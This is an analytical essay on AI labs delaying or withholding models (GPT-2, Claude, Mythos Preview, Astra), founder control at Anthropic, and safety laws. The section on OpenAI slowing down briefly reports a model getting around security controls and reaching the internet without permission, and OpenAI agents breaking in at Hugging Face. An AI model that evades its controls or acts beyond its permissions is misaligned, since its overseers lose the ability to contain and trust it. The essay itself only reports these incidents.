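An evaluator inside an AI company can warn the public about a model, but only the company can decide to delay its training or release. The company may lose customers, revenue and its lead, so delaying a model is a harder test of Amodei's theory than publishing a policy. If restraint spreads by example, rivals with comparable models should sometimes hold them back too, even without an accident or a government order.

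### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text, but withheld the full version, saying people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse in bulk. It first released a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

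OpenAI lost little revenue because it had no products to sell. But it lost some goodwill among academics, many of whom accused it of seeking publicity and making its results harder to check.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version of OpenAI's model and planned to release it, but followed OpenAI's example and withheld it after talking to the company's staff and others. He did not want to discourage labs from thinking before they published. Two Brown University graduates took the opposite view and released their copy in August, estimating that the computing to train it cost about $50,000. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in full in September, and Google released one several times larger in October.

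Companies did not copy the practice of holding back models, but Salesforce discussed possible misuse in its paper and consulted outside experts before publishing. That was unusual for a language model in 2019, and it suggests that developers were beginning to feel they should explain a full release. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused.

Within a few years of GPT-2's release in 2019, most leading American labs were keeping their best models private. Commercial incentives explain this better than OpenAI's initial decision to hold back GPT-2, though that decision may have made the practice easier to defend. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and a company can't charge much for a model that anyone can download.

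### The chatbot Anthropic kept to itself

Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company later said it had not wanted to speed up progress by showing what such a model could do. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, once Claude was no longer far ahead of publicly available models.

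Anthropic probably lost much of the consumer market by holding Claude back for about a year. ChatGPT became the better-known product, and its mobile audience was still far larger than Claude's in early 2026. Amodei told *Time* in 2024 that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was not clear-cut.

OpenAI could hardly have followed Anthropic's example, because Anthropic had not announced its decision to wait. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders released ChatGPT quickly after hearing rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is true, keeping the decision quiet was a mistake, since OpenAI knew it had a competitor but didn't know that the competitor was waiting. The public got its first popular chatbot a few months later than it might have, and from OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

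### Mythos Preview

Anthropic was far more open about Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it announced that it would not release the model generally because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, so they could repair important software first. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in free use of the model.

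The restriction lasted about nine weeks for models of this class. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model. During those weeks Anthropic gave up sales of its strongest model to most customers, though it was reportedly short of computing power and might have struggled to serve them all.

A week after the announcement, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model with fewer restrictions on security work, to vetted defenders only. It had started vetting security researchers in February, so it did not get that idea from Mythos. Later in April it put GPT-5.5 on general sale with filters against misuse, whereas Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to a list of approved users. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the two models performed about equally well on its hacking tests.

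It is harder to tell whether Google was following Anthropic's example. Google received Mythos Preview through Glasswing, and in October it released its own leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to selected users. But companies often try out new software on a few customers first, so the limited release is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence.

By August OpenAI was also holding back a general model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused some internal work on a model called Astra and delayed its wider release because it was much better than earlier models at security tasks. Anthropic had the same concern in April, and had since shown that a company could postpone a release for that reason and remain among the leaders. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also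 cites reasons specific to OpenAI, namely its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might have reached the highest cyber threshold in the company's safety framework. The delay was short, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

### OpenAI slowed down first

OpenAI also delayed training before Anthropic did. On the day OpenAI explained its reasons for caution, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after one of them got around the company's security controls and reached the internet without permission.

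By then, OpenAI's leaders were publicly asking for a slower AI race. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described those appeals three days before Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. Around the same time, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other labs at a staff meeting, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Siddiqui was sceptical, and noted that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. When Amodei's essay appeared, Altman endorsed it and said the shift towards safety would have downsides but be worth it, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Bloomberg, 2026).

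Anthropic's delay in November may therefore have followed OpenAI's example, so it would be wrong to look only for companies that held back models after Anthropic did. The main difference between the two cases is that OpenAI stopped after its controls had failed, while Anthropic says it had no incident and no credible sign of one.

### Anthropic's three steps in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken three steps:

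- It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable.

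Anthropic's safety policy did not require the training delay, because the company had removed its general commitment to pause in February. Amodei said it needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and might extend the delay if progress by January was too slow. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints the passage in which he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

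Anthropic gave up less than the headlines implied. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that all of Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale, including two released on 9 November. Smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei expected it to recover "some (but far from all) of the delay". The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum he wants the law to require.

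Moving staff may cost more. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

### Why six weeks might mean two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of the delays. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The main reason is that Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods during the delay, with help from the models they already have, and use those methods when the large training run starts.

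If better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result threefold each year, as in the example in Anthropic's safety policy, they save about 12 per cent over six weeks. A training run that would have taken 100 days from November would then take about 88 days from January, so the model would be finished 30 days late instead of 42. The forecasters' estimate is much lower still because they ask when AI as a whole becomes dangerous, which depends on far more than when one model is finished.

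They expect the 14-day wait to have a larger effect than postponing a single run, because it applies again to every new model. If it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during each wait because they could keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from one forecasting model, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Predictions about how AI will speed up its own development are also very uncertain, but the argument that a delay achieves little if research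 continues does not depend on the exact figures.

Lifland and colleagues welcomed the six-week waiting period, partly because it would give Anthropic practice at pacing its own research. They favour a much longer pause, though, negotiated with China if possible. A delay can also be useful even if it doesn't postpone any dangerous capability. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, the next model will be safer from theft whenever it arrives.

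### OpenAI's reply

Later on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

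In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, the text-prediction score it had recently published. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a limit on perplexity would help but would be weaker than other proposals, partly because developers could find ways around it. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary on the essay, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

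OpenAI pointed to its September pause, which it said had come "at a real competitive cost", rather than announcing a new delay to match Anthropic's. By 5 December no other leading developer had announced a matching delay either. Five days is too short to conclude that none will, especially since Anthropic began its own delay before announcing it.

The essay is also poor evidence that Anthropic influenced OpenAI, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based on perplexity the week before. The two companies were moving towards the same public position, and each could now cite the other in support. Both said that slowing down alone put them at a disadvantage, and asked for rules that would bind everyone.

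### The charge of marketing

In April Altman dismissed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos as "fear-based marketing", comparing the company to someone who announces a bomb and then sells shelters. Calling a product too powerful to release is certainly good publicity, and researchers had made the same complaint about GPT-2. But within two weeks Altman said that OpenAI would release its next specialist security model first to selected defenders, which made his criticism harder to take seriously.

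*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an independent review published in June by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Anthropic had therefore described a real danger, though it probably made the model sound more exceptional than it was.

Outsiders have less evidence about the November delay. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed to the staff moves, which are harder to explain as publicity. An embedded evaluator could settle much of this by checking whether Anthropic had scheduled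 a large run for November.

Investors do not seem to have regarded the delay as a serious loss. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had joined the stock market on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent when trading opened after the essay. The essay may not explain the whole rise, because Nolan reports that rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had also spread that weekend. Critics could take the rise as proof that the announcement was marketing. It could equally encourage rivals, because executives who worry about how investors will react to a pause have now seen a company announce one and become more valuable.

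### Respectable restraint or lost ground

Supporters of unilateral restraint hope that each delay makes the next one easier to defend. Events in 2026 partly fit that hope. Altman mocked a restricted release in April and delayed one of his own in August, and by November the heads of both companies were describing their pauses as responsible conduct. A company that sold a model with similar hacking abilities and no safeguards would now have to explain itself, but nobody yet expects a developer to justify starting a training run on time.

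The opposite fear is that a careful company, by holding back, lets a careless one overtake it. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, uses illustrative odds to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. If things would go well 80 per cent of the time with Anthropic in front but only 60 per cent with anyone else, he argues, stopping would make the world less safe.

His figures apply less clearly to a short delay. Suppose six more weeks of safety work would raise Anthropic's odds from 80 to 82 per cent, but might let a rival with 60 per cent odds get there first. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of being overtaken because of it is below about 9 per cent. A company with a long lead could easily accept that risk, but one level with its rivals might not. The calculation also depends on Anthropic being safer than its competitors, which they would dispute, and leaves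 out the possibility that a rival responds to the delay by slowing down too.

How much a company loses by holding back a model depends on whether it delays release or training. By not releasing Claude in 2022, Anthropic gave up a new market while users were forming habits, and it never caught up with ChatGPT among consumers. During the training delay in 2026, it kept selling its products and its researchers kept working. If the AI Futures Project is right that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, the delay probably does little to help competitors in research either. Critics who call it too small to matter therefore cannot also claim that it lets OpenAI or China win the race.

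A longer pause would do more for safety but let competitors gain more ground, and no leading developer has tried one alone. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's presence at the frontier also induces others to race towards superintelligence. If that effect is large, a six-week pause would do little to offset it.

### A secret two companies shared

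On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website, did not name the affected algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the companies also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and restricted access to the findings.

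Both companies had told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The government urged organisations to move faster to newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, which rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

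Neither company clearly led the other here, and the government's role makes it impossible to say what each would have done alone. Waiting to publish was also much easier than waiting to release a new model. Computer security researchers have long given organisations time to fix serious flaws before publishing details, so both companies had an established norm to follow. Keeping quiet also didn't require either company to give up a product or risk losing customers to the other.

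Under this arrangement, independent cryptographers cannot check the findings, and the owner of an affected system has to trust two companies and the officials they consulted about how urgent the problem is. The findings may not stay secret, either. The joint statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs", and a developer elsewhere that found the same weaknesses would not have to consult Washington.

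## Founder control and company structure

Shareholders bear much of the cost when a company delays a product, and at most companies they can vote out the directors who approved the delay. Anthropic's new shareholders cannot, because control stayed with its seven founders and a trust when the company went public in November 2026. Founders of technology companies had spent two decades getting investors used to such arrangements. AI labs have also tried structures meant to protect a mission rather than a person, but these have spread much less.

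### More votes than shares

A company with dual-class shares issues two kinds of share, which usually have the same claim on profits but different numbers of votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder keeps 20, with ten votes each, and the public buys 80, with one vote each. The founder then has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71 per cent, with a fifth of the equity. The founder could keep selling shares and still hold a majority of the votes until their stake fell to about 9 per cent of the equity.

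For most of the twentieth century, the New York Stock Exchange refused, with few exceptions, to list companies whose shares carried unequal voting rights. It dropped the rule in the 1980s. The best-known users of such shares were newspaper families, who argued that the shares protected serious reporting from investors who wanted quick profits. Larry Page and Sergey Brin borrowed the argument when Google went public in 2004. In a letter to investors, they cited the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* as precedents and admitted that the structure was unusual for a technology company.

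Shares with unequal votes later became more common. LinkedIn, Groupon and Zynga all listed with them in 2011. When Facebook did the same in 2012, Mark Zuckerberg owned about 28 per cent of the company but controlled about 57 per cent of the votes, partly because other shareholders had let him vote on their behalf. Snap went further in 2017 and sold shares with no votes to the public.

Ritter (2026), a finance professor at the University of Florida, reports in *Initial Public Offerings* that none of the 22 technology companies that went public in 1980 had two classes of share, compared with 15 of 31 in 2025. Across all industries, 41 per cent of companies that went public in 2025 had two classes, up from about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

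Google's example probably encouraged other founders to seek control, since its shares did very well and its founders were famous. Founders also became better able to demand it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) reports that founder-controlled companies with unequal votes made up 18 per cent of American flotations from 2017 to 2019. It attributes this to founders' bargaining power, because a founder can insist on keeping voting control when investors have plenty of money and few good companies to put it in.

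About half of new technology companies still give every share one vote, so investors don't expect unequal voting. But founders who want it no longer have to justify it much.

### Investors object, then buy

Large investors fought unequal voting rights. After Snap went public, S&P Dow Jones barred companies with unequal voting rights from joining its main American indices, including the S&P 500. Funds that track an index must buy shares in the companies in it, so exclusion could reduce demand for a company's shares. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked the American exchanges to require that unequal voting rights expire within seven years. The exchanges did not agree, and S&P dropped its ban in 2023.

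Stock exchanges had their own reason to accept founder control, since an exchange that insisted on equal votes risked losing listings to one that didn't. Hong Kong's exchange refused to accept the way Alibaba's partners controlled its board, and in 2014 it lost the company's $25 billion flotation to New York. Hong Kong changed its rules in 2018, and London relaxed its own in 2021. Competition for listings thus led exchanges to lower standards they might otherwise have upheld.

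Investors who disliked shares with unequal votes often bought them anyway, perhaps because the shares did well. Lichtenberg reports Ritter's finding that technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class of shares trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control improves a company, because the founders with the most promising businesses are also best placed to demand control.

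### DeepMind asks too late

DeepMind's founders had much less bargaining power because they sought most of their protection after selling the company. As part of the 2014 sale, Google agreed to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google never disclosed the board's members.

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google, its parent company, for more independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure without shareholders, like those some charities use, so that no single company would control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. DeepMind depended on Google's money, and in 2019 alone Google wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Google executives continued to oversee DeepMind's work, and in 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI laboratory.

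The lesson other founders could draw was to settle control before taking the money. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to.

### OpenAI's cap comes off

As a non-profit, OpenAI could not sell shares, so in 2019 it created a company that could take money from investors but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission.

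That board used its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but it could not keep the company going without the employees who wanted him back. They also stood to gain from a share sale that the dismissal had put in doubt.

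In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would have given up control. Former employees and others objected, the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, and OpenAI backed down in May 2025. Under the settlement of October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent of the company and appointed its directors. The restructured company no longer has a cap on profits, and the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

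The foundation's formal powers look strong, but at the start its board and the company's had nearly the same members, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. The agreement with the attorneys general may not be final. A critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask them to modify it if the structure made it harder to go public at a good price.

### The public benefit form

OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic has been since it was founded. Directors of an ordinary American company are expected to put shareholders' financial interests first, while directors of a public benefit corporation must balance those interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. That duty gives them a legal defence if they give up profit for safety.

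The law does much less to make them do so. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance the interests. At a listed company, they must own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by an unsafe model could not sue to enforce this duty.

xAI took a similar form in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped it by May 2024, as CNBC later discovered. Google and Meta never adopted it. When OpenAI announced its choice in May 2025, it described the form as standard among companies building human-level AI, and named Anthropic and xAI as examples, apparently unaware that xAI had left a year earlier.

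This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because a rival cited Anthropic by name. But OpenAI's old structure had limited investors' returns, which Anthropic's never did, so Anthropic's example helped OpenAI justify a looser financial arrangement. OpenAI would presumably have changed its structure anyway, since it needed far more capital than investors would provide under a cap, and public benefit status was an easy concession to its critics.

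### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect a growing number of its directors, now four out of seven. They also choose their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. The aim is for people who gain nothing from higher profits to choose most of the board.

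No other leading developer has set up a comparable trust. OpenAI's foundation does a similar job, but it grew out of the 2015 non-profit, so OpenAI did not copy it from Anthropic. A rival that set up such a trust would have to let outsiders choose its directors, and would gain little in sales or recruitment. Outsiders also had trouble judging whether the trust worked. Anthropic kept the trust agreement private until the flotation, and loops (2026) complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, that the public could not tell who really governed the company.

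The same post points out a practical weakness. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. For at least four months, the trust therefore lacked the board majority it had a right to. The board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break most ties.

It is also unclear how much the trustees know about the danger they are supposed to guard against. The first group included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, who left in 2024. Lichtenberg lists the four serving in October 2026: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good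 governance rather than AI safety. The directors it has chosen fit that description, including Reed Hastings of Netflix and Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis.

### What the flotation changed

Until 2026 Anthropic's founders had no extra votes. In August The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give them extra votes to insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out five classes of share.

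| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
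| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Shareholders decide most matters by general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. According to loops, ordinary shareholders previously elected two of those directors and Anthropic's investors elected the third. The founders can now fill all three seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) confirms from the final prospectus that the trust still chooses four directors, though one of them needs additional approval.

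Anthropic's founders need almost no equity to keep control, whereas the founder in the 100-share example needed 9 per cent. Each of them owned about 240 million ordinary shares at the time of the filing, so together they had roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company. They would still have 50.1 per cent of the vote, and issuing more shares cannot dilute that percentage.

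The founders' share has limits. It belongs to the group, so Dario Amodei cannot use it alone the way Mark Zuckerberg can use his shares at Meta. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. It expires after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the founders' company. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should gain power as the founders leave.

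For now, the founders have ways around the trust. Fortune reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could dissolve it. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule it together. The trust is therefore strongest when the staff or the founders agree with it. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that employees lose their voting shares if they join a competitor, so the staff who vote will mostly be those who stayed.

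Investors hardly objected. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's duty to the public. The IPO still broke the record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though nobody knows how much the shares would have sold for if they had carried meaningful voting rights.

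### Whose judgement the votes protect

Supporters of founder control can point to Anthropic's training delay, which Amodei announced 11 days after the shares began trading. A large investor who disliked the delay could have campaigned to replace the board at an ordinary company, but such a campaign would have been pointless at Anthropic. The founders' pledge to give away most of their shares also supports the argument, because founders with smaller stakes lose less from a delay and can more easily put safety first. If a delay costs the company $1 billion, founders who own 10 per cent lose $100 million, while founders who own 2 per cent lose $20 million.

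Critics worry about the same arithmetic. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that unequal voting rights become more dangerous with time, because founders' skills go out of date and their stakes shrink, so they bear less of the loss from their mistakes. A founder with 2 per cent of the equity who wastes $1 billion also loses only $20 million. Zuckerberg spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while Meta's shares fell by almost two-thirds in 2022, and the other shareholders could only complain or sell.

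Both arguments assume that the founders' judgement matters most, and the record of founder-controlled companies suggests that it does. Page and Brin still held a majority of the votes at Google's parent in 2025, when the company dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Their control had protected whatever they and their managers wanted, and what they wanted had changed. If Anthropic's founders came to believe that safety required them to race, the votes would protect that decision too. The trust is supposed to check them, but it has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). It can only replace directors and give advice, and there is no public record of it overruling the company's leaders.

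Special voting rights also do not protect a company from its creditors. Zinner reports that Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of commitments, mostly for computing, falling due in the year after 30 September. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven chip and technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom, had bought $26 billion of its non-voting shares alongside the flotation. Some of these companies also finance its computing under conditional contracts, and Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has put pressure on Anthropic. Still, a long pause would reduce Anthropic's revenue while it still had bills to pay.

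Founder control also makes rivals harder to influence. A careful newcomer needs allies such as pension funds, which own shares in most large companies and could in principle press all of them to adopt the same safeguards. In 2024 Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal for a report on the risks of misinformation from its AI. By the sponsors' count, more than half of the votes from independent shareholders were in favour, but the proposal failed with about 17 per cent support when the votes of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, were included.

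## From company practice to law

A newcomer that persuades a legislature to require its practice can reach rivals that customers, staff and investors have failed to move. Mark Zuckerberg has the votes to defeat a shareholder proposal at Meta, for example, but the company would still have to obey the law. The law also stops rivals from undercutting the newcomer. In the earlier example of five labs, each lab gained 6 by dropping a costly safeguard. If a law made dropping it cost more than 6 on average, through fines or blocked sales, all five labs would have no incentive to drop it.

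Amodei accepts that companies setting an example is not enough. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies" as a complete solution, because a single defecting company could put the public at risk.

### An industry that policed itself

The American chemical industry spent the 1990s trying to raise its standards without a law. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices. For example, companies had to keep reducing their waste, but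 the codes did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and the programme did not require outside verification.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the programme with non-members, using the toxic emissions reports that American plants must file with the government. Their data cover 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to the programme, and they owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type.

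Members improved no faster than non-members. In two of the four statistical models, they improved more slowly. In the other two, which allowed for lasting differences between companies or plants, the gap was too small to be reliable. Companies that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to join. The association had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox suspect that some companies used membership as cover.

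The finding that members did no better is more reliable than the finding that they did worse. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them appear to pollute more. Emissions across the industry fell by almost half over the decade, and non-members began improving faster after 1990. The programme may therefore have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

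Nuclear power operators did better with a similar body that was backed by a federal regulator, according to research that King and Lenox cite. Twice the body gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

The chemical industry later tightened its programme, Responsible Care. It told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

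AI developers' first safety frameworks had the same weaknesses as Responsible Care. Each company set its own targets, judged its own compliance and faced no penalty from the others. Outsiders could at least measure chemical emissions, because the law required every large plant to report them, but no comparable data existed for AI.

### A company that had the rules rewritten

Uber went to the opposite extreme by entering a regulated market first and changing the rules afterwards. Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, use that term for a business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. In an earlier draft, Barry and Pollman (2016) describe how companies such as Uber do it:

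1. They start in a legal grey area, or simply break the law. Uber reportedly ignored an order to stop from transport regulators in San Francisco, its first city.
2. They grow until they are "too big to ban". Uber cut its fares so far that it sometimes paid part of the passenger's fare itself.
3. They turn users into campaigners. When Virginia ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its customers there the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds of them complained within days.
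4. They use ordinary lobbying to settle the matter. Uber hired a team of lobbyists in Virginia, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told officials to leave its drivers alone. Uber's lobbyists then submitted a proposed temporary permit, which the state granted.

California created a new legal category for companies like Uber in 2013, and most other states later passed laws of their own. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter call this pattern "disruptive regulation", in which taxi companies kept their old rules while Uber got separate ones that suited it better. Uber's victories did not always last. In 2015, New York's mayor dropped a plan to limit the company's growth after its supporters sent city hall over 20,000 emails in five days, but the city imposed a limit in 2018. Legal scholars disagree about whether this way of changing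 the law is harmful. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that it can create overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback.

A safety-focused lab would struggle to copy Uber. Uber's riders were defending a cheap service they might lose the next day, whereas few Claude users would email an official to demand an assessment of biological risks. Uber also wanted permission to operate, so it could win if officials did nothing, but a lab that wants to bind its rivals needs legislators to act. The most useful thing it can offer them is proof that a company can follow the rule and stay in business.

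### Three sets of rules

California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of the companies' safety frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53 and the European rules apply now, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers must comply with the EU's AI Act, and the most straightforward way to show that they do is to follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

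| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | September 2025 | December 2025, amended in 2026 | July 2025 |
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | The same | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
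| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework | Write a safety framework; give regulators a risk report before release; usually involve outside evaluators |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
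| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois has since enacted its own law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

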